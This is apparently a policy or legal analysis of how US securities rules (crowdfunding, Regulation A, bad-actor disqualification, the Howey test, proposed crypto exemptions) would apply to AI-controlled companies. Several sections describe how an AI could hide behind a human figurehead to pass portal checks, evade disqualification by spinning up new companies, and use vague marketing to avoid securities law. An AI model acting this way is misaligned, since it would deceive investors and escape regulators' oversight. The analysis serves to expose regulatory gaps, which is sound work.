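FINRA settled its first case against a portal, uFundingPortal, in 2016. The case concerned a group of start-ups with implausible business plans and nearly identical offering terms. An AI system that formed many companies from one template might produce a similar pattern, which an attentive portal could spot.

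FINRA has also found portals hosting offerings that omitted the names of officers and directors or the positions they had held over the past three years. This information is some of the easiest for a portal to check, and without the names nobody else could investigate the people in charge.

These cases don't show how often portals keep out fraudulent companies, because portals rarely announce whom they turn away. Crowdfund Capital Advisors calls fraud in the market "de minimis", but its letter gives no figure and the firm is campaigning for looser limits.

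### A $20 million cap?

In 2020, the SEC decided to raise the crowdfunding limit from the original $1 million to $5 million. Part of the industry now wants a limit of $20 million. Crowdfund Capital Advisors resubmitted a petition for this in July 2026, and Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Small Business Forum Report* lists the increase among the forum's top recommendations for early-stage companies.

The crowdfunding limit is still $5 million, but the SEC could raise it as part of a broader revision of the exempt offering rules that is on its agenda. The SEC's Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee put crowdfunding policy on the agenda for its 27 October meeting. Alois (2026), in *There Are Other Changes Needed If Reg CF Funding Cap Is Raised*, reported on 11 November that participants at a recent committee meeting had firmly supported a higher limit, but described the change as something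 the SEC "may consider".

The letter's own data suggest that the limit affects few companies. Of 10,899 offerings since 2016, only 94 (less than 1 percent) raised $4.5 million or more. It is also doubtful that the limit generally explains why 323 offerings ran alongside a Rule 506(c) placement, although the letter cites it as the reason $422.6 million went into that less transparent market. The placements averaged about $1.3 million, so many of these companies could probably have raised the whole amount through crowdfunding. Some may have wanted a separate offering for wealthy investors.

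An AI-controlled company could already combine the two exemptions, raising up to $5 million from the public and an unlimited amount from accredited investors. A higher limit on public fundraising would matter most to a company that appealed to small investors but could not persuade wealthier ones. The intermediary would run the same checks on a $20 million offering as on a $5 million one unless the SEC strengthened them.

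The letter estimates that a $20 million offering would bring in about 8,200 investors. A company with that many shareholders and more than $10 million in assets can be forced into regular SEC reporting, which includes Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. Existing rules don't count crowdfunding investors if the company has no more than $25 million in assets, keeps up its annual reports and uses a registered transfer agent. A company that outgrew this exemption would need officers willing to certify its reports.

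Crowdfunding issuers have a lighter reporting duty. They must file an annual report within 120 days of the end of each financial year. A company with fewer than 300 holders can stop after one report, and one with no more than $10 million in assets can stop after three. A company that fails to report keeps the exemption for securities it has already sold but cannot use crowdfunding again until it catches up.

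### Regulation A's two tiers

Regulation A allows much larger offerings. The SEC must approve the company's offering document for use before any sale, a step called qualification. The issuer chooses between two tiers:

- **Tier 1** allows up to $20 million in 12 months. The financial statements need not be audited unless the company already has an audit. There is no federal limit on how much each investor can buy, but the offering must also satisfy the securities regulators of each state where the company sells.
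- **Tier 2** allows up to $75 million in 12 months. The company needs an audit and must file annual and half-yearly reports afterwards, but the states do not review the offering. An investor who is not accredited can generally spend no more than 10 percent of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater, unless the securities will trade on a national exchange.

The investor with a $60,000 income and a $40,000 net worth could therefore put $6,000 into a Tier 2 offering, twice the crowdfunding limit. The Tier 2 limit also applies to each offering separately, so she could invest that much in each of several offerings.

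Most companies choose Tier 2. From June 2015 to the end of 2024 it accounted for 81 percent of qualified offerings and 93 percent of the money sought, according to the SEC's staff report. (The SEC has also proposed an exemption for crypto-assets with the same $75 million limit, as described in Orrick's *SEC proposes tailored securities offering framework for digital asset investment contracts* (2026).)

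The issuer must be a company formed in the United States or Canada, with its principal place of business in either country. SEC staff treat that as the place from which the company's officers, partners or managers primarily direct its activities, which assumes that the company has such people. A company with an American figurehead who directs nothing would appear to pass. If a company had no human managers and its software ran on servers in several countries, its principal place of business would be hard to identify.

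### Form 1-A and SEC qualification

The company files its disclosure on Form 1-A, which needs essentially the same signatures as Form C. On the form, it must describe the business experience of its directors and executive officers over the past five years, along with certain criminal convictions and bankruptcies. It must also file a lawyer's opinion that the securities are legal.

SEC staff review a Regulation A filing much as they review a registration statement. Qualification commonly takes about two to four months from the first filing. *Reg A And Reg CF* (Alois, 2026) contrasts this with crowdfunding, where the company only has to submit a notice filing.

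In some respects, the SEC has more control over a Regulation A offering than over a registered one. Regulation A has no equivalent of the 20-day rule for registration statements, so an AI-controlled company could not wait out the staff's objections. The SEC can also temporarily suspend the exemption before holding a hearing, which it cannot do with a stop order against a registered offering.

Liability is narrower than in a registered offering. Section 11 does not apply, so signing Form 1-A does not in itself make the figurehead liable to every buyer. Buyers can sue anyone who offered or sold them the securities using a false document, but a seller who proves reasonable care is not liable. They can also sue for fraud, which is harder to prove.

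### How much do Regulation A offerings raise?

Companies raised $1.2 billion under Regulation A in the year to June 2025, about five times as much as through crowdfunding. Offerings that qualified during that year sought roughly $3.6 billion. That suggests companies typically raise well under half of what they seek, but the comparison is rough because companies can keep selling for years after qualification. Some of the $1.2 billion came from older offerings, and some of the newer offerings had barely begun.

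The average investment was $2,300. At that size, a company would need more than 32,000 investments to raise $75 million, which would take a large marketing operation even for an AI system.

Regulation A issuers are typically better established than crowdfunding issuers. They are 6.7 years old and have 19 employees on average, although only one in eight makes a profit. Of the companies that have completed a crowdfunding offering, 58 percent were less than three years old, and the average number of employees was eight. A newly formed AI-controlled company with one human on its payroll would look less unusual in crowdfunding than under Regulation A.

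### Who has to look at the people in charge?

The two exemptions give outsiders different jobs:

| Outsider | Crowdfunding | Regulation A |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Checks the backgrounds of officers, directors and large holders | Not required |
| SEC staff | No review before sales begin | Review the disclosure before sales begin |
| State regulators | No review before sales begin | Review Tier 1 offerings |
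| Accountant | Reviews or audits the accounts above $124,000 | Audits the accounts in Tier 2 |
| Lawyer | Not required | Gives an opinion on the securities |

Of the two, only crowdfunding requires an outsider to investigate the people who run the company. In a Regulation A offering, the SEC's staff read what the company writes about its managers but do not have to meet them. A Tier 2 auditor might notice if the chief executive could not explain the accounts. A Tier 1 offering may have no auditor, although a state regulator could ask its own questions.

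Even the crowdfunding rules do not require a human at the portal to meet the company's officers. A background check is largely a search of court, regulatory and identity records, and software could do most of it.

Suppose the figurehead is a real man with a clean record who holds 60 percent of the votes and follows the AI system's instructions. The portal's check would correctly confirm that he exists, that no regulator has banned him and that he has no relevant convictions. It would not show who runs the company, because it is designed to find people with a record of misconduct, and neither he nor the AI system has one.

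A portal could find out more by going beyond the minimum checks. For example, the employment history of a robotics company's head might look odd for that job. The portal would probably learn more from an unannounced video call, in which he had to explain the product and the budget, than from another database search. If he could not answer, the portal would have reason to doubt the company's other statements and could no longer simply rely on them.

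If a company told the portal that an AI managed it, the portal would have to decide whether AI control "raises concerns about investor protection", and whether it could assess the risk of fraud by a manager with no history. Many portals would probably refuse the offering, although one that specialised in technology might expect it to be popular. An honest company could therefore find it harder to get onto a platform than one that hid the AI behind a figurehead. The dishonest company would be committing fraud, however, and the portal would have to cancel the offering if it found out before the sale closed.

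## Whom do the bad-actor rules screen out?

A company cannot use Rule 506, Regulation A or Regulation Crowdfunding if a court or regulator has punished it, or certain people connected with it, for particular kinds of financial misconduct. Regulation A had such a rule decades before Rule 506 did. Congress ordered one for Rule 506 in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC adopted it in *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" From Rule 506 Offerings* (2013). A disqualified company that sells anyway has no exemption, so its buyers can demand their money back under section 12.

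A disqualified company loses some exemptions but can still raise money. It can register an offering on Form S-1, although Juarez and colleagues explain that the SEC's May 2026 proposal would bar issuers with certain fraud orders from using the shorter Form S-3. It can also sell privately under section 4(a)(2), which has no bad-actor test. Free Writings (2021) reports that some companies choose that route just to avoid checking everyone the rules cover. Companies that do so cannot advertise the offering and must comply with state securities laws.

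### Who is a covered person?

Rule 506(d) applies to these "covered persons":

- the issuer, its predecessors and affiliated issuers
- its directors, general partners and managing members
- its executive officers, and any other officers who take part in the offering
- anyone who holds 20 percent or more of the votes
- promoters connected with the issuer at the time of the sale
- anyone paid to find investors, and that person's own directors and senior officers

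Investment funds must also check their managers. Rule 262 of Regulation A, set out in the eCFR's *Disqualification provisions*, has nearly the same list but omits fund managers. Rule 503 of Regulation Crowdfunding is stricter about officers, because it covers all of them.

Under the bad-actor rules, anyone who makes policy for a company counts as an executive officer, even if the company calls them a consultant. The SEC relied on this definition when it decided not to cover everyone with "actual control" of an issuer. An actual-control test would have required a long inquiry into each company's affairs, and the SEC expected that a shareholder who really ran a company would fall into another covered category.

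That assumption is sensible for humans, but an AI system that makes policy is not a "person", so it falls into none of the categories the bad-actor rules cover.

### Which events disqualify?

The three rules have largely the same triggers. The eCFR gives these periods for Rule 506:

| Event | How long it disqualifies |
|---|---|
| Conviction connected with securities sales, false SEC filings or certain financial businesses | 10 years, or 5 for the issuer, its predecessors and affiliated issuers |
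| Court injunction over similar conduct | 5 years, if still in force |
| Bar by a state financial regulator, a federal banking or credit union regulator, or the federal commodities regulator | While the bar lasts |
| Final order by one of those regulators based on fraudulent or deceptive conduct | 10 years |
| SEC order that suspends, limits or bars someone in the securities business | While the restriction lasts |
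| SEC cease-and-desist order over intentional or reckless fraud, or over unregistered sales | 5 years, if still in force |
| Suspension or expulsion from an exchange or FINRA | While it lasts |
| SEC stop order, or suspension of a Regulation A offering | 5 years, and while a case is pending |
| Postal Service order over false representations | 5 years |

Each period runs from the date of the conviction or order, not from the misconduct. Whether someone is disqualified can depend on which penalty the authorities choose. On 13 November 2026 the SEC censured a former sales agent of Pacific West Capital Group for selling unregistered securities and acting as an unregistered broker. InvestmentNews' *SEC censures Pacific West sales agent but declines industry bar* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement division had asked for a bar, but the SEC found no intent to deceive. A bar would have disqualified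 the agent, but a censure does not, according to the SEC staff's guide for small companies, though a separate injunction or order still could.

Like a stop order, a cease-and-desist order over unregistered sales requires no proof of intent, so the SEC could issue one against a company run by software. American CryptoFed could not have used Rule 506 while the SEC's stop-order case over its Form S-1 was pending, and this bar did not require a finding that any person had done wrong.

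### How many offenders are there?

The SEC searched its own cases from 2007 to 2011 for sanctions that would have triggered the new bad-actor rule. It found 2,578 people and entities, or about three for every 100 Rule 506 offerings in that period. Many of them, such as insider traders, had nothing to do with raising money. The SEC estimated that about 1,212 had taken part in unregistered offerings. These figures leave out state regulators' cases and offenders who were never caught, and they don't show how many offerings the rule has since prevented.

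Individuals accounted for 70 to 78 percent of the triggering events each year, so the rules depend heavily on individuals' records. An AI-controlled company may have only one individual to check.

The number of new disqualifying records also depends on how many cases the SEC brings. Haynes and Boone's *SEC Enforcement Highlights FY 2025* (2026) describes a "precipitous drop" in the number of actions and the severity of sanctions in fiscal year 2025.

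### Reasonable care and waivers

A company keeps its exemption if it made some factual inquiry, did not know about a covered person's record, and could not have found out with reasonable care. The SEC declined to prescribe steps for the inquiry, partly because issuers differ, but said that questionnaires may be enough when nothing looks suspicious. It also noted that no central database holds all the relevant court and regulatory orders.

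An AI system could send the questionnaires and search the public records itself, probably more thoroughly than many small companies do. If its figurehead has a clean record, it does not need the exception.

The SEC can also waive a disqualification for good cause. Under SEC staff guidance, the applicant has the burden of showing good cause, and that burden is "significantly greater" after a criminal conviction or an intentional or reckless violation in a securities offering. No waiver is necessary if the court or regulator that issued an order advises in writing that the order should not disqualify anyone.

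Large firms received 82 percent of the 201 waivers that the law professor Urska Velikonja counted between July 2003 and December 2014. Knight, writing in *American Banker*, objected that this share means little unless we know who applied, and pointed out that the SEC's chair had recently reported approving only about half of the requests for two types of bad-actor waiver. Small firms seem to fare worse in enforcement generally. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) found 565 settlements since 2008 that put companies out of business or took away their trading privileges, and nearly all involved smaller firms.

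Waivers may be getting easier to obtain. Since September 2025 the SEC has considered a company's settlement offer and its waiver request together, and the company can withdraw the offer if the SEC refuses the waiver. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy* (2025) welcomes the change but says there is little information about how likely any request is to succeed. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to presume that companies meeting certain conditions should get a waiver.

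A change of control is one ground for waiving disqualification, but it would be awkward to apply to an AI-controlled company. In 2013 the SEC refused to lift disqualification automatically after such a change, because offenders might fake one. But it expected its staff to grant waivers promptly if control had really changed and the people responsible had left and lost their influence. An AI-controlled company could dismiss its figurehead and claim that control had changed while the software that caused the violation stayed in charge, so the staff would have to ask who had made the decisions.

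### Does the developer or operator count?

An AI system cannot acquire a disqualifying record under the bad-actor rules because courts cannot convict it and regulators cannot bar it. The rules might still apply to the people behind the system.

The most promising category is "promoter", which covers any individual or legal entity that directly or indirectly takes the initiative in founding the business. An operator who told an AI system to start a company and raise money would very probably qualify, even if the system chose the business and filed the papers. Acting through other companies would not help the operator, because the definition includes indirect initiative.

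However, the rules cover a promoter only if the promoter is connected with the issuer at the time of the sale. The founder in Bayern's scheme might have no connection after withdrawing, so Form D could list a promoter whose record no longer counted under those rules.

A developer that only licenses a general-purpose model has not taken the initiative in founding a company. However, the definition of a promoter also covers anyone who receives 10 percent or more of the proceeds in connection with the founding. If a new company raises $1 million and pays $150,000 of it for access to the model, a literal reading might make the developer a promoter, but a court would probably treat the payment as an ordinary business expense.

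The bad-actor rules do not separately cover control persons, as section 15 of the Securities Act does. An operator who keeps making policy counts as an executive officer, but one who leaves all decisions to the software would be covered only as a promoter or a large shareholder. Even if the rules covered all operators, they would exclude only those with a disqualifying record.

### Can a new company replace a barred one?

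Suppose the SEC orders an AI-controlled company, Alder, to stop selling unregistered securities. Alder cannot use the exemptions for five years. The same AI system then runs a new company, Cedar, which has a different figurehead and no owners in common with Alder.

Alder's record would disqualify Cedar if Alder were its predecessor, which generally means that Cedar had acquired most of Alder's business and assets. Copying software makes this hard to establish, because Alder still has everything it had before. The two companies might be affiliates, since the same system runs both, but the SEC staff's guide counts affiliated issuers only if they are selling securities in the same offering. (The SEC's proposed crypto rules are broader on this point, since they would limit an issuer and its affiliates to one use of the startup exemption for the same or a similar asset, according to Sullivan &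 Cromwell.)

The SEC's best argument would be that Alder was Cedar's promoter. A company can be a promoter, so if Alder paid to set Cedar up or arranged its formation, Alder's record would count. If somebody else founded Cedar, that person would be the promoter, and might have a clean record.

A human offender who tried the same thing would be in a weaker legal position. If the SEC's order named a man who then ran Cedar through his sister, he would still function as Cedar's executive officer. Cedar could not claim reasonable care because it knew who ran it, so his plan would work only while nobody found out.

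Robert Shumake allegedly had hidden control of two crowdfunding issuers. Investors and the portal could have looked up his criminal conviction once they knew his name, whether or not it was disqualifying.

Even if the SEC proved that the same AI system ran Alder and Cedar, it might be unable to show that Cedar was disqualified. It could still sue Cedar for fraud if Cedar had misled investors about its management, and seek a new order against Cedar for any new violation. The SEC does pursue many entities at once. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) describes 38 separate actions in one month against entities accused of using false filings to pass as legitimate US investment advisers. But each action takes staff time, and an AI system can form another company cheaply.

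### Would identifiers for AI agents help?

One proposed remedy is to give AI agents persistent identifiers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an agent's actions to a human who can be held accountable for them, much as banks' know-your-customer checks tie transactions to people. "Thick" identification distinguishes one agent from another, so that the law can impose consequences on the agent itself.

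Thin identification would add the operator's record to a disqualification check. If the SEC had sanctioned the operator over Alder, an identifier naming the same operator would reveal the link to Alder when Cedar tried to raise money. This would work well against a human who kept launching fraudulent companies, but would be much less useful if the operator had escaped sanction or had died. Arbel and colleagues write that an earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* by Alan Chan and others, could solve the thin identification problem but not the thick one.

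Thick identification would give the agent a record of its own. A check on Cedar would then turn up the order against Alder even if every human involved was new. But it is hard to decide what the record should attach to. Thousands of honest companies may use the same model as Alder, so disqualifying the model would punish all of them. Disqualifying one running copy would achieve little, because the system could start another. Arbel and colleagues estimate that creating a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

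Their own solution attaches identity to a company, the A-corp, which acts through a unique digital certificate and must have identifiable human owners. A record attached to the certificate would remain if the company changed its software, but it would not automatically follow the software into a new A-corp. The check would then again depend on whether the two companies had the same human owners.

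Either kind of identifier would also require the SEC to add AI systems or their operators to the list of covered persons, and to treat having run a disqualified company as a disqualifying event. Someone independent would then have to check the identifier. Crowdfunding portals could do this as part of their background checks, but in a Rule 506 offering the issuer checks its own people, so an AI-controlled company would be reporting on the system that runs it.

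## When is a token sale a securities offering, and who is the issuer?

Registration requirements, the exemptions and the bad-actor rules apply only to sales of securities. Sellers of crypto tokens often argue that their tokens are something else, such as a currency or a product to use. Most tokens are not stock or notes, so the dispute is usually about whether the seller is offering an investment contract.

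### The Howey test

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of citrus grove in Florida, and a sister company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit under contracts that usually ran for ten years and could not be cancelled. Most buyers were business and professional people from other states who knew nothing about growing oranges, and the sellers told them to expect profits of about 10 percent a year. Although the buyers had bought land on paper, the Court held that they had bought a share in a fruit business, because they had invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits "solely from the efforts of the promoter or a third party".

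An investment of money need not be in cash. Buyers usually pay for tokens with other crypto-assets, and courts accept this as an investment of money. Someone who receives tokens as wages is in a different position, as a later case shows.

A common enterprise usually means that investors gain or lose money together. Howey's companies pooled all the fruit and divided the net profits, so no owner had a right to the oranges from particular trees. The SEC once suggested that this element was optional, but now accepts that it is required.

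The buyer must also expect a profit. Securities law generally does not apply to something people buy to use or consume, so a token that only pays for file storage is hard to call an investment. But many tokens can be both used and traded for profit, and in those cases the seller's marketing matters a great deal.

Finally, the profit must come "solely" from the efforts of others, though lower courts do not apply that word strictly. They ask whether people other than the investor make the "essential managerial efforts" on which the enterprise depends. Clerical and technical tasks do not count, even when the business could not run without them.

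Howey lost even though some buyers had declined the service contract, because the Act prohibits unregistered offers as well as sales. The Court added that an honest mistake about the law was no excuse. An AI system that sincerely misjudged whether its token was a security would therefore have no better defence than a human who made the same mistake.

### The DAO

The DAO was the first organisation to test these rules with software in place of managers. The German company Slock.it and its founders wrote the code. In April and May 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for some 12 million ether, a crypto-asset, then worth about $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share any profits. Before they had funded anything, an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the ether.

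After investigating The DAO, the SEC warned in July 2017 that the securities laws cover sales by "virtual" organisations, whatever terminology or technology they use (SEC, 2017). The DAO had never filed formation papers, but the SEC still treated it as an issuer because the Securities Act covers unincorporated organisations.

The SEC concluded that The DAO's investors did not manage it themselves, even though they could vote on proposals. Slock.it had chosen the curators who decided which proposals reached a vote, and thousands of pseudonymous token holders could not easily organise to overrule them. Investors also relied on Slock.it to fix problems. The SEC brought no charges, so no court reviewed this reasoning. The SEC's reasoning depended on finding humans whose efforts mattered, which was easy because Slock.it's founders had promoted the project in public.

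### The boom of 2017

The SEC issued its warning during a boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a seller publishes a description of a project, called a whitepaper, and sells tokens to anyone who sends crypto-assets. *Digital Tulips?* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2018) covers 4,003 completed and planned ICOs that raised $12 billion, nearly all of it after January 2017. Investors earned an average of 179 percent between the sale and the first day of trading, a gap that averaged 16 days. Judging by activity on their Twitter accounts, only about 44 percent of the projects were still active 120 days after the sale ended.

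Estimates of fraud depend on whether one counts offerings or dollars. In a 2018 study, Satis Group, a firm that advised on ICOs, classified about 80 percent of 2017 offerings as scams but found that they had received only about 11 percent of the money. Satis defined scams loosely, relying partly on what online communities thought of a project.

Token sales could be very fast. The web browser company Brave raised about $35 million in under 30 seconds in May 2017. Preparing the sale took much longer, but unlike a conventional IPO, it did not have to wait for a regulator, auditor or underwriter to finish a review. An AI system would be best suited to this kind of fundraising, since it consists of writing documents, publishing code and answering strangers online.

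Token buyers had little idea who was in control. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman, Sklaroff and Wishnick, 2019) compared the promises of the 50 ICOs that raised the most in 2017 with their code. Many lacked the protections against insiders that they had promised to include in their code. Although the industry talked of replacing trust in people with trust in software, a significant number had undisclosed code that let a central party change the rules.

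### Telegram's two-stage sale

Some sellers tried to comply by selling at first only to wealthy investors. In early 2018 the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion from 175 buyers, promising to deliver a token called the Gram once it had built a new blockchain. Telegram treated the agreements as securities and relied on Rule 506(c) for its American buyers. It argued that the Grams themselves would be a currency by the time it delivered them, so buyers could resell them freely.

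In March 2020 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, rejected this division. The buyers had paid far less than the expected market price, and Telegram needed them to spread Grams widely for the project to succeed. Castel therefore treated the private sale and the expected resales as one scheme to distribute securities to the public, in which the first buyers acted as underwriters. He blocked delivery of the Grams, and Telegram later agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

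An AI-controlled company that used Rule 506(c) to sell discounted tokens, expecting the buyers to resell them to the public, would risk losing the exemption for the whole sale, as Telegram did.

### Ripple and Terraform

Judges in the same New York court then disagreed about sales on exchanges. Ripple Labs had sold a token called XRP for years without registering it. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres divided its transactions by type, with the results that the National Law Review's *Court's Ruling Splits Partly in Favor of SEC and Partly for Ripple* (2023) describes:

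| Transaction | Investment contract? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to institutions under written contracts, about $729 million | Yes | Buyers expected Ripple to use their money to raise XRP's value |
| Anonymous sales on exchanges, about $758 million | No | Buyers could not know whether they were paying Ripple |
| XRP paid to employees and service providers | No | Recipients had not invested money |
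| Executives' own sales on exchanges | No | Buyers did not know who was selling |

The distinction depends on the fact that an exchange matches buyers with sellers without telling either who the other is. In the part of the opinion republished by HackerNoon, Torres reasoned that these buyers could not reasonably expect Ripple to use their money, since it might have gone to any other holder of XRP.

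Her ruling gave the least-informed buyers the least protection. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to follow it 18 days later in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd*, where the SEC accused a crypto company and its founder, Do Kwon, of a multibillion-dollar fraud. Rakoff wrote, in a passage quoted by JD Supra, that *Howey* "makes no such distinction between purchasers". A buyer who hears a company promise to make a token valuable can rely on that promise whether the token comes from the company or from a stranger.

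The SEC asked Torres to let an appeals court settle the matter. The request covered both the exchange sales and the payments for services. Torres denied it (SDNY, 2023), so the conflict remained.

Rakoff went further in December 2023 and ruled before trial that Terraform's tokens were securities. Powell (2024) notes that they included a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value. Buyers don't expect to profit from a steady value alone, but Terraform had offered holders a return for depositing the coin in a related program called Anchor. DLA Piper (2024) objects that this reasoning could make any asset a security if its owner can use it to earn something. The objection has some force, though Terraform had promoted the coin and the deposit program together, much as Howey had sold land and cultivation together.

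Rakoff was also unpersuaded by Terraform's claim that another of its programs, Mirror, was decentralised. Terraform's own team did Mirror's core development and maintenance. If an AI-controlled company called its project "autonomous", a court would probably also ask who was doing the work.

In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to stop violating the registration rules and to pay $125 million; the SEC had asked for roughly $2 billion. Both sides appealed. After the change of administration they tried to settle for $50 million and have the order lifted, but Torres refused. They dropped their appeals in August 2025, which left the penalty and the order in place. Because no appeals court ruled, neither judge's view of exchange sales binds other courts.

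### The March 2026 interpretation

The SEC set out its position on 17 March 2026 in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), issued jointly with the CFTC, the federal commodities regulator. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that this document replaces a 2019 SEC staff framework. The document interprets *Howey* rather than replacing it, so a court hearing a buyer's lawsuit could disagree. The SEC has since proposed exemptions for some token sales, called Regulation Crypto Assets.

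The interpretation distinguishes a token from the deal in which someone sells it. Most kinds of token are not securities in themselves, and the SEC lists Bitcoin, ether and XRP among those it calls digital commodities. But a seller can offer any of them as part of an investment contract, as Howey did with land. This happens when an issuer persuades people to invest by promising essential managerial efforts from which they would reasonably expect a profit.

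Whether the sale is a securities offering then depends on the promise made to buyers. The promise must come from the issuer or someone speaking for it, and must reach buyers before or during the sale. Promises made on an official website, in a whitepaper or through the company's usual social media account all count. A promise probably creates an investment contract if it includes a detailed plan with milestones, staff and funding, but probably does not if it is vague and offers no workable plan.

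This gives sellers an awkward incentive to be vague, because an issuer that tells buyers exactly what it will do with their money is more likely to fall under the securities laws than one that tells them almost nothing. An AI system could easily produce enthusiastic marketing that never commits to anything. It might find fewer buyers that way, although the ICO boom suggests that many people will buy tokens even when they are told little about the project.

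A token can also stop being subject to an investment contract. If the issuer promised to build a payment network and has built it, buyers are no longer waiting for the issuer to deliver, and later sales of the token are not securities transactions unless the issuer makes new promises. The same is true if the issuer publicly abandons the project, or if so much time passes without progress that nobody could reasonably expect it to continue. Until then, even a resale between strangers can be a securities transaction if buyers would reasonably expect the original promises to remain connected to the token. The SEC's position on resales is closer to Judge Rakoff's than to Judge Torres's.

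If the original sale needed registration and had none, buyers keep their claims even after the token separates from the investment contract, and an issuer that lied or abandoned its promises may still be liable for fraud. Davis Polk says the most prominent question the SEC left open is when, and for how long, a token remains subject to an investment contract. The SEC judges whether an issuer has kept its promises by the issuer's own description of them, so whether it has delivered "decentralisation" depends on how it defined the word.

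### Are an AI's efforts "the efforts of others"?

This question is usually easy to answer. For example, an AI-controlled LLC might sell $10 million of tokens and promise to build a marketplace for computing power within a year, with the fees going to token holders. The LLC would be the issuer, and its tokens would need registration or an exemption, because it is a legal person distinct from the investors and has promised to do the work. Under *Howey*, it doesn't matter that software does the work, just as it didn't matter that Howey's company used tractors.

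The law is harder to apply if there is no LLC and the AI system itself holds the keys to a crypto wallet, publishes the same plan and sells the tokens. The "third party" in the 1946 opinion presumably meant a person, and the Act places its duties on persons. The SEC also distinguishes managerial efforts from the programmatic operation of a crypto network, which is why it does not regard Bitcoin as a security. A defendant could argue that buyers of the AI's token also rely on a program, though a more complicated one.

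The opposing argument starts from the word "others", which *Howey* defines by contrast with the investor. The buyers of the rows of 48 trees needed protection because they had handed over their money and could not run the business themselves, and investors in the AI's marketplace are in the same position. The Court also insisted on looking past form to economic reality so that new schemes would not escape securities law.

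This second argument is stronger when the AI system exercises judgement. A system that picks a market, negotiates with suppliers and changes its strategy when sales fall is doing a chief executive's work. Buyers cannot predict its decisions by reading its code, the way they can with a program that manages nothing and only issues new coins on a fixed schedule. No court has decided the point, but one that called such work "ministerial" would have to explain why the same decisions were managerial when a human made them.

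The SEC calls a crypto system decentralised if it operates autonomously and no person or entity controls it. A system completely controlled by one AI might meet that definition, because the AI is not a person, even though the system would not be decentralised in the ordinary sense. The SEC was evidently thinking of networks that nobody runs. It could close the gap by adding software to its definition of a controlling party, or by treating whoever can shut the AI down as the one in control.

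### Whose promises are they?

Under the March interpretation, a token that comes with no promises is not part of an investment contract, because buyers would have no reasonable basis for expecting anyone to earn them a profit. *Howey* supports this, since its buyers were "led to expect" profits by a sales talk. But courts may be readier than the SEC to find a promise in a seller's conduct. Rakoff considered Terraform's "actions and statements" together, so someone could still argue that an AI system had made a promise if it said nothing but visibly spent the proceeds on building a network.

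If an AI system makes promises, they are usually attributable to someone else. A company that lets a chatbot run its official account has chosen to speak to the public through it, and could hardly disown a roadmap posted there just because no employee wrote it. Under the interpretation, statements by the affiliates and agents of an issuer or promoter also count. A human who gives an AI system a wallet and tells it to raise money would be a likely candidate for promoter or seller, even without having seen the whitepaper.

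It is harder to identify an issuer when the AI system acts for nobody. On a literal reading, there would be no issuer whose promises could create an investment contract, so buyers would lose the protections attached to one when they have the least recourse. A court might avoid this result by treating the arrangement as an unincorporated organisation, as the SEC did with The DAO and a federal court later did with Ooki DAO. But those organisations had human participants. If the only humans involved are the token buyers, this theory would make the victims part of the issuer. A regulator would probably look first for whoever set the system running, or for an exchange or promoter that helped sell the tokens, because section 5 binds "any person" who takes part in an unlawful sale.

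The GOAT token shows that an AI system may need to promise very little to profit from a token. In October 2024 an unknown person created GOAT on a website for launching tokens, inspired by the posts of Truth Terminal, a semi-autonomous bot that the researcher Andy Ayrey had built and still supervised. The bot promoted the token to its followers, and within weeks the total supply was worth more than $1 billion at market prices. Strangers had sent some to the bot's wallet, so it became rich on paper without issuing anything. The SEC would now probably call GOAT a meme coin, which it regards as a collectible whose price depends on popularity. The creator had promised no managerial efforts, and the SEC does not count promises by an unaffiliated fan unless the issuer authorises them or the two collude. The SEC could reach a different conclusion if the creator had given the bot tokens in return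 for a promise to build a business around GOAT. Outsiders would have struggled to prove such a deal without knowing who the creator was.

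## Who could use the crypto exemptions the SEC has proposed?

No company can use the exemptions in the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) yet, because they are only a proposal. The SEC issued it on 18 August 2026 and accepted comments until 20 October. It may adopt final rules, which could differ from the proposal, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* points out. Congress could also intervene. The Clarity Act, a wider bill on crypto markets, failed a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026, though such a vote does not formally end a bill. KPMG's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) noted that month that the SEC might change its proposal if legislation passed in 2026.

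The proposal contains a startup exemption for small token sales and a fundraising exemption for larger ones. Both apply only to an investment contract that involves a token and nothing else, and the token must not itself be a security. A company could not use either exemption to sell digital shares or a bundle of tokens and stock.

### The startup exemption

An issuer could raise up to $5 million in total over four years. Before offering anything, it would post its disclosure on a website of its choice and file a notice called Form NOR on EDGAR. The form is very short. It asks for:

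- the issuer's name and, for an entity, the place where it was formed
- a phone number, an email address, and the address of its main office, if it has one
- the name of the token
- the address of the website
- a signed certification

The website disclosure covers ten topics, including the promises made to buyers, the use of the money, management, the supply of tokens and the risks. For most topics, the issuer describes whatever is material instead of answering detailed questions. It does not have to provide financial statements, and SEC staff do not review anything before sales begin. The issuer can advertise and sell any amount to anyone, and buyers can resell immediately.

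The number of buyers would not trigger regular reporting either, because the SEC does not regard these contracts as equity and their holders would not count as shareholders.

The SEC estimates that compliance would cost each issuer $48,641, including a final report. It assumes four hours of work on Form NOR and 50 on the website disclosure, at $635 an hour. An AI system that wrote the documents itself could presumably spend much less, though a human would still have to appear before a notary to get access to EDGAR.

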